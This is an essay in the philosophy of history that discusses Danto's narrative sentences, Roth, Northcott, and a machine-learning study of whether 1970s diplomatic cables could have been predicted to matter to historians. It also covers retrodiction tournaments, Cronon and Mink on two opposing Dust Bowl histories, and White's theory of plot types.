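Biologists can sometimes measure the difference. Roth recounts an experiment that John Beatty and Isabel Carrera discussed in 2011. Researchers started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in identical environments and preserved samples every 500 generations. After 31,500 generations, bacteria in one population had gained the ability to feed on citrate. When the researchers restarted that population from samples taken before the change, the ability arose repeatedly. It did not appear in the other populations. The ability was therefore not bound to evolve from the common starting point, but it had become much more likely in one population some time before it appeared. A historian of these bacteria can say when the path to citrate use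 began and, separately, when that outcome became likely. Historians cannot restart Europe from 1618, so they have to judge how open the future was from less direct evidence, such as the peace terms people seriously considered.

### Whether some events need a story

Roth draws a stronger conclusion from narrative sentences than Danto's schema requires. He asks whether an explanation that takes the form of a story could take another form without loss. The story of the radiator could, because Hempel's derivation explains the same event. Roth argues that others could not, and he calls these essentially narrative explanations. Roth (2020) gives them four features in *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation*. Only a narrative sentence can express what they explain. Nobody can separate the event they explain from the story that explains it. Unlike a chemical reaction, the event does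 not belong to a standard type. Different narratives do not add up to one comprehensive history.

Roth's main example is Hilberg's book, which presented the murder of Europe's Jews as an administrative process, carried out by officials in many offices through memoranda and routine. That event has no single place or date. When the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper reviewed the book in 1962, he stressed that it was not merely a compilation of documented facts, and Roth thinks that what was new was mainly how Hilberg arranged them. Roth concludes that a historian creates such an event by describing it, though without making anything up. The killings happened, but nobody could ask what caused this process until someone had put its pieces together.

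Much of this is persuasive, but it applies to some narrative sentences better than others. Working out that a war which began in 1618 lasted thirty years requires a list of dates, hindsight and some agreement about which conflicts to include, but hardly a story. Hilberg's process is a better case, because a reader needs to see how the offices' work fitted together to understand what he was explaining.

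Roth also holds that when earlier conditions give no basis for expecting an outcome, only a sequence of events can account for it. Beatty and Carrera made a similar point with the image of a path full of forks. Nobody can deduce the turn taken at each fork from what came before, so an explanation has to supply the turns one by one. Hempel's form of explanation can still do this, since his conditions can hold at different times and could include both the election of Frederick in 1619 and the Swedish landing in 1630. *The Logical Skeleton of Darwin's Historical Methodology* defends Hempel's side even in evolutionary biology, arguing that the evidence offered for evolutionary narratives shows that they involve instances of laws. The researchers who found that the bacteria's history mattered also learned this by rerunning that history and comparing the results, not from a narrative.

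Roth's argument shows that historians sometimes need a narrative to identify the event they are explaining, but it gives less reason to think they need one to find out what caused that event.

### The same delay outside history

Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, accepts that historians need narrative sentences and that an Ideal Chronicler could not write them, but denies that this makes history special. Northcott criticises, among other works, Roth and Beatty's 2024 chapter *When Does an Event Become a Cause?*, which argues that questions about an event's causes "cannot even be asked" until someone has categorised it as something to explain. Northcott replies that the same delay occurs in other sciences, that existing theories of explanation can accommodate it, and that it has almost no practical importance.

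The examples of delay are of two sorts. In one, a biological population splits, and nobody can tell for many generations whether the two groups will become separate species. In the other, the evidence was present from the start, but observers lacked the idea they needed to understand it. Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831, and neither noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. Astronomers took photographs that included black holes before anyone had the concept of a black hole.

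| Case | What observers lacked | Could the right idea have supplied it then? |
|---|---|---|
| Prague, 1618 | Knowledge of the next thirty years | No |
| A population splits | Knowledge of what its descendants would become | No |
| The Welsh valley, 1831 | The idea that a glacier had shaped it | Yes |
| Old photographs of the sky | The concept of a black hole | Yes |

The biological case parallels Danto's, but the valley and the photographs do not. A visitor who understood glaciers could have explained the valley to Darwin on the spot, but nobody in Prague could have told the Chronicler that it was watching the start of a thirty-year war. Mink's view partly defends Northcott, since Mink thought that lacking later concepts limits what people can say about their own time as much as lacking later events does. But the two limits differ, because new ideas can overcome only the first.

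Northcott could have found a better example in seismology. Seismologists call a tremor a foreshock only if a larger earthquake follows it, so "the foreshock struck at noon" is a narrative sentence in geophysics. This example and the splitting population are enough to show that narrative sentences also occur outside human history. Roth can accept that, since he applies his own account to evolutionary biology.

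Northcott uses Woodward's theory to show that other theories of explanation can handle Danto's cases. We can ask what would have happened without the violence in Prague, as long as we ask afterwards. If the nobles had negotiated, there might well have been no war in 1618. It is much less clear that their violence made the difference between a short war and a long one, for which the Swedish and French interventions matter more. Woodward's test therefore handles the narrative sentence and also separates why a war broke out from why it lasted so long, two questions that the phrase "began the Thirty Years War" combines. Roth would answer that nobody could have asked the second question without hindsight. Northcott agrees, and points out that this is equally true for every theory of explanation, including Roth's.

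The claim about practical importance is harder to accept. *What did Danto show?* argues that everyone already knows that an explanation has to wait if the facts it depends on are still undecided, and that this is no reason to abandon current research. That is fair for research, but people also have to decide what to write down and keep, and they cannot wait for hindsight. A parish clerk in Lincolnshire in 1642 had no reason to record more about the birth of Isaac Newton than about any other baby. If people are usually poor judges of what will matter, even conscientious record-keepers will often leave out what later historians most want.

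Danto's argument shows that contemporaries cannot know which events will turn out to be important. It cannot settle how poor their judgement is, because people can often guess well about things they cannot know. How well contemporaries guess is an empirical question, and researchers have since tested it on American diplomatic cables from the 1970s.

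## Diplomatic cables from the 1970s: a test of Danto's claim

In the 1970s, American embassies sent most of their important news to Washington by cable, and from 1973 the State Department stored the cables electronically. Decades later, the department's historians chose some of them for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American diplomacy. Risi, Sharma and three colleagues (2019, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared the two collections to test how well anyone could have predicted at the time which cables historians would later choose. The historians had chosen 1,723 of the 1,952,029 cables from 1973 to 1979, fewer than one in a thousand.

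The researchers used each cable as a rough stand-in for an event, since the department required diplomats to divide long reports by subject. Ideally, observers would have rated every event's importance as it happened, and historians would have rated the same events decades later, but nobody has such ratings, and historians disagree about what counts as one event. Most cables concerned travel schedules, embassy social functions and other routine business. A fair test needs such trivia because people at the time had to pick out the important events from it.

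### Scoring the cables

Nobody had asked the diplomats which of their cables would interest historians, so the researchers inferred their views from the labels they had put on the cables. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and gave positive or negative weights to 22 labels. The weights of a cable's labels add up to its contemporaries' score. The label "Cherokee", which marked a cable for the attention of the president or secretary of state, raised the score, while a tag for administrative business lowered it.

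The researchers also built a "simulated ideal chronicler", named after Danto's observer who records everything but does not know the future. This machine-learning model consisted of many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a cable, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model used the labels and the text, which the researchers had summarised as a mixture of 500 topics, or groups of words that tend to appear together. They trained it on cables from 1973 to 1978, each marked as chosen or not chosen by the historians, and tested it on cables from 1979.

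Both methods give every cable a score, and the researchers flag the cables above some cut-off. *Precision* is the share of flagged cables that the historians chose. *Recall* is the share of the historians' choices that the method flagged. Someone who flags a single cable, correctly, has perfect precision and almost no recall. Someone who flags every cable has perfect recall and almost no precision. The F1 score combines the two:

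F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 1 if there are no mistakes and is close to 0 if either precision or recall is very poor. The researchers reported the highest F1 that any cut-off could give.

### What the two methods found

When the researchers mixed the 1,723 chosen cables with an equal number of others picked at random, the contemporaries' score had an F1 of 0.86. With fifty other cables for each chosen one, F1 fell to 0.33. With a hundred it fell to 0.24, and in the full set to 0.05. For 1979, they could compare both methods on the whole year's cables:

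| All cables from 1979 | Contemporaries' score | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Chosen cables found, out of 168 | 17 | 27 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| F1, calculated from these counts | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The trained model did better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Only three of the historians' choices appeared on both methods' lists. The contemporaries' score tended to err on secret and urgent messages, such as reports of sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The model gave more weight to subject matter. It ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 per cent, although the embassy in Baghdad had not marked it urgent.

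The fall from 0.86 to 0.05 reflects only a change in the number of unimportant cables, because the diplomats' labels were the same in every sample. According to Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), a version of the model tuned to miss as little as possible discarded 96 per cent of the cables and kept 80 per cent of those the historians chose. In a balanced sample of 168 chosen cables and 168 others, a filter with those rates would flag about 134 of the chosen cables and seven of the others, a precision of 95 per cent. Among all 321,654 cables from 1979, it would flag nearly 13,000, a precision of about 1 per cent. Even a searcher who is good at telling the two kinds apart will produce many false alarms when looking for something so rare.

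By another measure, the contemporaries did rather well. A 1979 cable flagged by their score was about 42 times as likely as a random cable to end up in the official volumes. Risi and Sharma are still right to emphasise the low F1, because important events are rare. How much this matters depends on the decision at hand. An archivist with room for only 200 cables would lose most of what historians later wanted, but one with room for 13,000 could use the tuned model to save about four-fifths of it.

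Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in people's readiness to call things historic. The cables are weak evidence for this, because a diplomat who marks a message urgent needs someone to read it soon and may not expect anyone to remember it in thirty years.

### The cable about hiring gay people

The chosen cables that the model missed are more relevant to Danto than its false alarms. The most striking is a brief message from a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The official historians printed it in a volume for 1969–1976, but it had the second-lowest score of the cables they chose. It was unclassified, carried an administrative label, and resembled none of the other chosen cables. Homosexuality did not feature prominently in any of the 500 topics. Scholars can now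 see the message as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

That description depends partly on what came later, as Danto would expect, but some of the cable's importance was already visible. The department had dismissed 600 people on morals charges by the end of 1950, according to ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015), and in 1973 a federal judge ruled that sexual orientation alone could not justify dismissing a federal employee. A well-informed reader could have seen that a long-standing policy was in legal trouble. The model had no similar example to learn from, so its mistake reflects the limits of this kind of program as much as the limits of foresight.

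### How far the official volumes can stand in for history

By law, the official volumes cover major foreign policy decisions and significant diplomatic activity, according to the Office of the Historian's *About the Series*. A cable that mattered only to historians of medicine would therefore count as unimportant. The editors also have no reason to print every cable about a long negotiation. The researchers read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had flagged correctly. They calculated that counting these as successes would raise F1 to 0.24. Emily Erikson, a sociologist not involved in the study, pointed out that the selection also reflects the subjective judgement of a few historians.

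Another problem is that the historians had not finished covering 1979 when the journal accepted the study in April 2019. The Office of the Historian's *Status of the Foreign Relations of the United States Series* (2020) shows that the first volume on the Iran hostage crisis, which began in November 1979, came out in November 2020, and that the volume on the Iranian Revolution was still under declassification review. Yet the revolution was one of the subjects of the cables with the highest contemporaries' scores. Some of those cables may have counted as false alarms only because the relevant volume had not been published yet. Consistent with this, the historians had chosen about one in 1,900 of the 1979 cables, compared with about one in 1,050 from the earlier years. Repeating the test with the later volumes would show how much difference this makes.

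The trained model also had some hindsight about which subjects would come to matter, because it learned from choices that historians made decades later. In other ways it had far less information than Danto's Chronicler, since it had only the cables. A current language model would analyze their text much better, but its training data would also cover the decades after 1979, so its results would not measure foresight.

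Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but their results support a different claim. Danto's claim was about what people can know, while the study measures how well they can guess which events will matter. His argument would stand even if a model had picked out all 168 cables. A poor result could not prove him right either, because people also guess badly about things that are already settled, such as the contents of a sealed letter. On this evidence, it is hard to guess which events will matter, though the unfinished volumes probably make it look harder than it is.

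The results bear more on the charge of teleology. A historian who wrote about 1979 using only the official selection would leave out nearly all the cables that the contemporaries' score flagged. Readers would see people attending to what turned out to matter, even though much of their attention was elsewhere. The historian can correct this by putting some of the false alarms back into the story.

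### Predicting what closed archives contain

In *Predicting the Past* (*American Historical Review*, December 2025), Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues propose testing historians instead of diplomats. Before an archive opens, a historian would write down a prediction of what its documents will show, called a *retrodiction*, along with their confidence and reasons. Others would score the prediction once they could read the documents. Britain's National Archives withholds many government files for twenty years, and researchers often know that a file exists without knowing what it contains.

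Historians already make such predictions without stating them. One historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively stopped mattering in 1940, when Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt formed a close relationship. This implied that later files would contain little about the debts. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic have since shown that the debts kept causing tension for decades.

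Suppose this historian had given a 10 per cent chance that the later files would reveal a serious dispute, and a rival had given 70 per cent. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the files revealed a dispute, the first historian would score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the rival (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. One result could be luck, so a serious comparison would need many results.

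A historian can adjust a story to fit documents that are already open, but not documents that nobody outside the government has read. Writing predictions down also guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome more predictable than it was, because historians cannot later misremember what they expected. Some hindsight remains, since someone predicting the contents of Soviet files from the 1980s knows that the Soviet Union collapsed, but not what its leaders said to one another beforehand. Such retrodictions can therefore test the middle of a story whose ending is known. A historian who argues that the leaders gave up territory because they could no longer afford to hold it should expect the minutes of their meetings to show frequent concern about money.

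This also gives historians a way to settle some of the disputes that Dray left to judgement. If two historians weigh the same facts differently, each can predict what the unopened files will contain. Marc Trachtenberg, who co-wrote the article, has written that a strong interpretation "should have a certain predictive force". This is a milder version of Hempel's view that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, and it does not require the historian to state any laws.

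Gill and colleagues suggest several ways to collect retrodictions. The simplest is to add a paragraph of them to an article, much as the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did in 2000 for their explanation of the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War. Historians could also publish predictions before they visit an archive, or look for implicit ones in older books and check them against newer evidence. The most ambitious option is a tournament in which the organisers would collect newly released documents, give many participants the background and ask them to predict what the documents say.

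A tournament would produce enough answers to compare different kinds of historian. Philip Tetlock, who also co-wrote the paper, studied tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s in which experts made nearly 30,000 forecasts of world events. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas showed modest foresight. If the same is true of predictions about the past, readers should be wary of histories unified by a single grand theory.

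Some predictions will never be tested, because wars destroyed the records or nobody wrote anything down. Rival accounts may also predict the same documents, and then historians can't use the archive to choose between them. Gill and colleagues recommend that opponents agree in advance on which predictions would distinguish their views, which should help in disputes about causes and motives.

As of December 2026, no retrodiction tournament appears to have reported results, so how accurately historians can predict the unknown past is still an open question. Penn State's *Predicting the Past* describes a pilot project, involving several of the article's authors, to test up to 300 retrodictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt, partly through tournaments, but gives no findings.

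## Two histories of the Dust Bowl: Mink and Cronon on facts that fit opposite stories

A newly opened archive can settle a dispute between historians only if the two sides expect to find different documents in it. In 1979 Paul Bonnifield and Donald Worster each published a history of the Dust Bowl, whose emigrants Hempel had used as his example in 1942. They had read many of the same documents and agreed on most of the facts. Bonnifield described people overcoming a natural disaster, while Worster described a disaster that people had caused through greed. In *A Place for Stories*, the environmental historian William Cronon (1992) asked how two competent scholars could reach such different conclusions from the same material. He answered that they had told different stories, and that the upward or downward course of each book's plot gave its analysis much of its force.

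### One drought, two plots

Cronon sums up the plot of Bonnifield's history as "nature made a mess, and human beings cleaned it up". The trouble starts with drought. Families fight to keep their farms, go on building churches and schools, and come through. Bonnifield concludes that because these people stayed and worked the land, millions of others have since eaten better and lived in warmer homes.

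Worster treats dry years as normal in semi-arid country. In his account, the trouble began long before the 1930s, as people misunderstood and abused the land. He cites Georg Borgstrom, an authority on the world's food supply, who ranked the creation of the Dust Bowl among the three worst ecological blunders in history. Worster adds that nobody can blame this one on illiteracy, overpopulation or social disorder, because the culture was working as it was supposed to. He calls that culture capitalism and the disaster its "inevitable outcome".

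| | Bonnifield | Worster |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trouble begins | The rains fail | People misjudge and overwork a dry land, long before the 1930s |
| What does the damage | Nature | A culture set on dominating the land |
| What the farmers do | Endure and rebuild | Farm as their culture expects |
| Where the plot leads | To the prosperity of later decades | To ecological collapse |
| What the closing argument plays down | The families who left, and the part farming played in the dust | The courage of the families who stayed, and what they rebuilt |

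Cronon tested what a plot contributes by writing five centuries of Great Plains history as a bare list of events. Horses arrive, people fight a lot, the bison disappear, settlers plough the grass, crops sometimes fail and farmers begin to pump water out of the ground. He admitted that the result reads as if a child were trying to tell a story without quite knowing how. Even this list was selective, because he had chosen the events he thought important. A pure chronicle would give a colourful sunset in September 1623 as much room as the destruction of the bison herds. It would be impossible to write, and it would not explain why anything on the Plains had mattered.

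Plots also hide parts of the past. Frederick Jackson Turner, a historian of the American frontier, wrote of pioneers meeting "free land". Cronon points out that this heroic encounter is plausible only if readers overlook the people whose land the pioneers took. He also quotes Plenty Coups, a Crow chief, who ended the story of his people with the disappearance of the buffalo and said that after this nothing happened. Plenty Coups lived until 1932, but his story ends before any of the events that Bonnifield and Worster describe.

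### Grasping many events together

Louis Mink had died by the time Cronon wrote, but Cronon drew on his work, and Mink's theory explains much of what is odd about the two books. The philosopher W. B. Gallie had compared understanding history to following a cricket match, in which the spectator keeps watching because he wants to know the result. In *History and Fiction as Modes of Comprehension* (1970), Mink objected that historians already know the result, and so do most of their readers. A critic reading *King Lear* for the twentieth time does not wonder what will happen to Cordelia. Mink had also never heard a historian complain that knowing the fate of the Spanish Armada spoiled Garrett Mattingly's book about it.

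Mink concluded that understanding comes from *having followed* a story, when a reader can hold its earlier and later parts in mind at once. For example, William Faulkner's novel *The Sound and the Fury* opens with the confused impressions of Benjy, a man with a severe mental disability. Those pages make sense only to a reader who returns to them remembering the rest. Mink called this act "grasping together" and thought that every kind of understanding depends on it, because people experience things separately and have to bring them together in thought.

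Mink distinguished three ways of grasping things together. In the theoretical mode, a person grasps them as instances of a general law. In the categoreal mode, a person grasps them as examples of a category within a system of concepts, as a philosopher might sort everything that exists into kinds. In the configurational mode, which historians use, a person grasps them as parts of one particular whole.

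A dust storm can illustrate each mode. A physicist explains it by the wind speed at which dry, loose soil begins to move, which would be the same for similar soil in any country. Borgstrom's ranking is close to the categoreal mode because it classes the Dust Bowl with other cases as ecological blunders. A historian relates a particular field to the loan that led a farmer to plough it, the dry spring that left it bare and the family's decision to stay or go.

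Mink's *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument* (1978) explains why he thought theory could never do the historian's work. Anyone who knows the principles of mechanics can understand how a watch or a water mill runs. But a particular watch also has a career. Someone makes it, ships it and sells it, and its owner may give it away, pawn it or curse it for a missed appointment. Each episode calls for a new description of the watch that mechanics cannot supply.

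This is a good account of what a reader gains from a long history, but it doesn't establish whether the reader gains any knowledge. Conspiracy theorists also grasp many events together and find it deeply satisfying. Mink saw this difficulty, and by 1978 he doubted that historians could defend the truth of a narrative as a whole.

### Why true histories do not add up to one

Mink thought that most people assume, without noticing it, that the past is already an untold story that historians uncover piece by piece, even though they would agree that historians construct their narratives. He traced this assumption to the eighteenth-century idea of Universal History, according to which all human events belong to a single story with a single theme. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1784 that the theme was the slow growth of institutions that protect people from one another. In May 1789, less than two months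 before the French Revolution began, the poet Friedrich Schiller told an audience at Jena that only universal history could explain how Europe had arrived at a lasting peace.

Hardly anyone now expects to read the one true story of the human past, but Mink thought the idea of such a story survives in the belief that there is a fixed totality of "what really happened". He noticed that people understand Danto's Ideal Chronicler at once, and he thought they could do so only because they already held this belief.

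If the past were one untold story, true histories of its parts should fit together like chapters. Anyone can extend a chronicle by putting the entries for 1935 after those for 1934. Mink argued that narratives don't fit together this way, because each gets its unity from its own beginning, middle and end. Adding a second narrative turns the ending of the first into a middle. Sophocles' plays about Oedipus and Antigone, for example, would each be only an act if they made up a single play.

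If someone joined the two Dust Bowl books, with Worster's first, the result would be a coherent story about recovering from a mistake. Farmers strip the land, the soil blows away, the survivors hold on, and in later decades the nation eats better. Neither Worster nor Bonnifield wrote that story. It reduces Worster's catastrophe to a setback and makes Bonnifield's blameless farmers responsible for the damage they repair.

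The books support Mink on this point, though its significance is easy to overstate. The longer story could keep every fact in either book and every causal claim on which they agree. It would lose only the meaning each book's ending gave them. A geological map and a road map of the same county also do not combine into one readable map, but this does not mean the county lacks a definite shape. Mink himself denied only that the past has a narrative form of its own for historians to copy, and did not dispute individual statements of fact.

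His argument about truth is more troubling. Suppose a history consists of the statements p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. If it were only a list, it would be the conjunction

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ

which is true if every statement in it is true, and false otherwise. Mink thought that this describes a chronicle, whose only connecting phrase is "and then". A narrative relates its events in many other ways at once. It presents some of them as a failure, or as a plan that circumstances defeated, and it claims to be right about that too. Evidence can confirm a fact, and it can confirm a connection between two facts. Mink denied that it could confirm the combination of all the connections, since historians have no accepted procedure for testing one. Asked to defend the combination, a historian can only go through the evidence again in the same order. Mink compared the composer in an old anecdote, sometimes said to be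 Schubert, who was asked what his sonata meant and answered by playing it again.

The two books partly support Mink's view. The facts they share do not determine whether the Dust Bowl was a triumph or a disgrace. But Mink went too far in holding that evidence has no bearing on the choice between stories, as one of his own examples shows. Historians may have treated a ruler's decisions as arbitrary until somebody writes a narrative in which they all follow from one steady policy. The new account then replaces the old ones because it makes better sense of what the ruler is known to have done.

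A plot can also fail because one of its connections is wrong. Bonnifield's ending depends on the claim that millions have eaten better *because* these families stayed. If they had left, neighbours or newcomers might have bought the same land and grown the same wheat. In that case the families' endurance did little to feed the nation, and their triumph was a more private one, even though every date in the book is correct. Mink could reply that this criticism challenges only a single connection, which he had always allowed evidence to do. He would be right, but he would be conceding a good deal, because a plot's turning points consist largely of such connections, and a story that lost several of them would no longer be the same story.

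Mink built another argument on his objection that the past does not come already divided into events. The French Revolution can be a single event in one story and far too complicated to be one in another. Mink therefore held that historians abstract events from narratives, rather than building narratives out of events. Cronon agreed, writing in a footnote that events are probably impossible to imagine apart from their narrative setting.

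That cannot be the whole truth, because Bonnifield and Worster could not disagree if each were describing events that exist only in his own book. Both were plainly trying to explain why the same soil was in the air. The great dust storm of 14 April 1935 has a date and a path across the Plains, whichever story includes it. Mink's argument works better for "the Dust Bowl", which Bonnifield uses to mean a few terrible years and Worster uses to mean the last stage of a long process.

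Mink did not mean to discredit historians. James (2010), in *Louis Mink, "Postmodernism", and the Vocation of Historiography*, describes him as a defender of historical understanding who was hostile to the positivists and their demand for laws. Mink also kept the ordinary distinction between history, in which the historian asserts that each statement is true, and fiction, in which the novelist and reader agree to set that question aside.

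### What the farmers were already telling themselves

Carr objected that Mink had compared stories with physical events when he should have compared them with human experience. Physical events may simply follow one another, but histories are mostly about people, and human experience is never a mere sequence. In an example Carr took from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, someone listening to a melody hears each note in relation to the notes just heard and the notes expected next. People who act look further ahead, to their goal.

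A wheat farmer on the southern Plains fits this description. The farmer sows in autumn to harvest the following summer, so the ploughing is already a beginning on the day it happens. If the crop dies, the farmer doesn't need a historian to know that a plan has failed. Carr says that people sometimes change the story to fit events and sometimes act to make events fit the story. A family that decided to try one more season was trying to make events fit its story.

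Carr extends the argument to groups. For him, a community exists where people accept a common account of where they came from and where they are going, even if only a few of them put it into words. Cronon unintentionally gives a good example. In the 1880s William Hare, a missionary bishop in Dakota, described standing ankle-deep in the burnt grass of an empty wilderness where, a month later, a train would pull up and a town would begin. The settlers had their story of progress before the town existed. Bonnifield calls the people of the Dust Bowl "builders for tomorrow", and many of them would probably have said the same. To that extent, Bonnifield did not impose a plot on them from outside.

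That does not make Bonnifield's history the better one, because people's stories about themselves are often flattering. Carr allows that a historian may tell a very different story about a community from the one the community tells about itself, and claims only that both have the same form. He also concedes that people who are still acting can only imagine looking back on what they did, but he thinks the storyteller's view refines the one they already take. That seems right when a settler's plan works, but "refines" is too weak when a settler expected a town and the dust storms came instead, because the historian's ending reverses the one the settler imagined.

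Droughts, like the cholera in Soho, have no plans. Meteorologists can identify a drought's first and last months by measuring rainfall, but rainfall figures do not make it a turning point. The same figures fit both Bonnifield's use of the drought to open the crisis and Worster's use of it to expose damage that people had already done.

Markets are a harder case for Carr because they consist of people's plans, yet nobody plans the overall result. A farmer who must pay a bank $500 a year can cover the payment with 500 bushels of wheat at a dollar a bushel, but needs 1,000 bushels at 50 cents, so the fall in price is a reason to plough more land. If thousands of farmers reason the same way, the extra wheat pushes the price down again, and the ploughing exposes more bare soil to the wind. Each decision fits into some family's story, but none of those stories included this outcome.

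Carr distinguishes the "we" of people who build a house together from a "we" that merely abbreviates many separate acts. "We ploughed up the Plains" is largely an abbreviation. Worster, however, writes of a culture that "deliberately, self-consciously" set out to dominate the land, as though its members had acted together like the house-builders. By Carr's standard, that would be true only if people on the Plains had accepted such an account of themselves. Some may have, and historians could look for evidence in letters, newspapers and sales brochures. If most farmers turned out to have thought only that they were growing wheat, Worster would have to describe the same damage to the soil as the unplanned result of many separate decisions, and his story would no longer have a villain.

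The continuity view therefore explains why histories like Bonnifield's come so naturally, since their heroes had purposes and the historian reports whether they achieved them. It explains much less about histories of erosion and prices, where the historian has to find the connections between people's plans and decide where the process begins and ends.

### Limits on the stories a historian can tell

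Cronon says that the literary theorists persuaded him rather against his will. But environmental historians cannot easily hold that everything is a story, because they assume that soil and weather affect people whatever anyone writes about them. Cronon therefore looked for limits on what historians can say. Their stories must not contradict known facts, which rules out a history of steady progress on the Plains that never mentions the 1930s. The stories must also make ecological sense, so a historian cannot describe dust in the air if there was none. Colleagues and other readers also constrain historians by objecting to what they distort or leave out.

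The ecological limit is the most distinctive of these, and it bears on the dispute between the two books. James Malin, an earlier historian of the grasslands whom Cronon discusses, had collected reports of dust storms on the Plains from the nineteenth century, before farmers had broken much of the grass. These reports rule out any story in which only ploughing could raise dust, but they do not show that the storms of the 1930s would have been as bad without it. An investigator would have to compare ploughed fields with unbroken grassland on similar soil during the same dry months to show that.

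Critics can question each author about the other's material, asking Bonnifield about the quarter of farmers who left and Worster about the communities that recovered. How well this works depends on who the critics are, because Cronon's last limit protects readers only from mistakes that some historian is prepared to notice. Historians argued over Turner's frontier for decades, and for much of that time few of them asked whose land had been "free".

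Together, these limits exclude many stories but leave room for more than one. They don't establish a single true history, but they give evidence a larger role than Mink did when he claimed that it cannot favour one story over another. Cronon was left with a "chastened but still strong" belief that people cannot understand their place in nature without narrative.

### Causes, values and what the story is about

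Some of the disagreement between Bonnifield and Worster is about causes, and evidence could in principle settle it. If a study showed that half the dust would have blown without the farmers, Bonnifield would have to admit that farmers caused much of the damage, and Worster that nature caused the rest. Worster's claim that the disaster was "inevitable" needs a different kind of evidence, because it means that this culture on this land could not have avoided disaster. Severe drought returned to the southern Plains in the 1950s, when farmers were still working for profit but had changed some of their methods. If the land suffered much less because of the new methods, commercial farming did not have to end in collapse. If it suffered as badly, Worster's case is stronger.

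Bonnifield and Worster also disagree about values. Bonnifield counts food and warm houses as success. Worster judges success by whether people have learned to live within the limits of the land, and by that standard a rich harvest may only postpone failure. More facts will not make either historian adopt the other's standard, but they could still change a verdict reached under the same standard. For example, Plains farmers came to rely on pumping groundwater, so even someone who cares only about food and houses has a good reason to ask how long the water will last.

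The remaining difference is one of form, and it is smaller than the opposite plots suggest. Both authors could accept that many families held on bravely to land that their own ploughing had probably helped to ruin. Courage is a quality of the people, and the blunder lay in how they used the land. The books conflict only because each presents its own subject as what the Dust Bowl was really about. Bonnifield wrote that, in the final analysis, "the story of the dust bowl was the story of people". The documents may show that it was *a* story of people, and he could have written that without giving up any fact about the farmers. But no document could show that it was *the* story, so Mink was right here that the historian supplies something the evidence does not contain.

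## The French Revolution and the Annals of Saint Gall: White on plot

Paul Bonnifield and Donald Worster gave the Dust Bowl opposite plots while agreeing about most of the facts. Hayden White thought historians do this routinely, taking their plots from a small stock that readers already know from novels and plays. According to *A Loosely Knit Network* (Paul, 2019), philosophers of history from every school still define their positions by building on White's work or distancing themselves from it. In *Metahistory* (1973), White sorted the major nineteenth-century historians by the kind of story they told. In a 1980 essay, he used a monastery's list of years to ask why people want real events to form stories.

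### Four kinds of plot

According to White, a historian turns a chronicle into a story by marking some events as openings, others as turning points and others as conclusions. The historian then shows what kind of story it is through *emplotment*, shaping it so that readers gradually recognise it as a romance, tragedy, comedy or satire. White took these four types from the literary critic Northrop Frye.

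Historians also argue about why things happened, and their books imply some view of how society ought to change. White distinguished four kinds of argument and four ideologies, and thought that each tends to go with one of the plots:

| Plot | How things turn out | Kind of argument | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | A hero struggles against the world and rises above it | *Formist*: brings out what is unique about each person, people or event | *Anarchist*: a free community should replace the state |
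| Tragedy | The hero falls, and the onlookers learn what limits people live under | *Mechanistic*: looks for laws that govern events | *Radical*: society needs new foundations, and soon |
| Comedy | Opposing forces make peace, at least for a time | *Organicist*: treats events as parts of a larger, developing whole | *Conservative*: society should change slowly, as a plant grows |
| Satire | People's hopes and ideas prove unequal to the world | *Contextualist*: connects an event with others around it at the time | *Liberal*: people should adjust their institutions through law and debate |

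White described these pairings as affinities, and he needed to allow for exceptions. He himself wrote that Jules Michelet combined a romance and a formist argument with liberal politics. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote history as tragedy, which should go with radicalism under White's scheme, but in 1849 he was foreign minister in a government that put down a radical demonstration in Paris. White thought such mismatches create the tension that makes a great historian's work distinctive. He may be right, but if both matches and mismatches fit the theory, it is hard to see what could count against the pairings.

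White thought that four figures of speech, from metaphor to irony, underlay all this and shaped how a historian saw the past before any plot or argument. Matravers (2022), in *Non-Fictions and Narrative Truths*, judges that this part of the theory has held up less well than White's direct comparison of history with fiction. White's claim that historians choose their plots does not depend on the pairings or the figures of speech.

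### The Revolution as romance and as tragedy

In *Metahistory*, White titled one chapter "Michelet: Historical Realism as Romance" and another "Tocqueville: Historical Realism as Tragedy". Both men wrote about the French Revolution, Michelet in a history published between 1847 and 1853, and Tocqueville in *The Old Regime and the Revolution*, published in 1856.

Michelet's hero is the French people. In his account, nobody plans or orders the attack on the Bastille on 14 July 1789, and a whole city has the same idea at once. The high point comes exactly a year later, when delegations from all over France meet in Paris for the Festival of the Federation. Michelet describes the old barriers between provinces and classes falling away, and strangers recognising one another as members of one nation. He treats the violence of the following years as a fall from that day, but still sees the day as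 proof of what the people can be.

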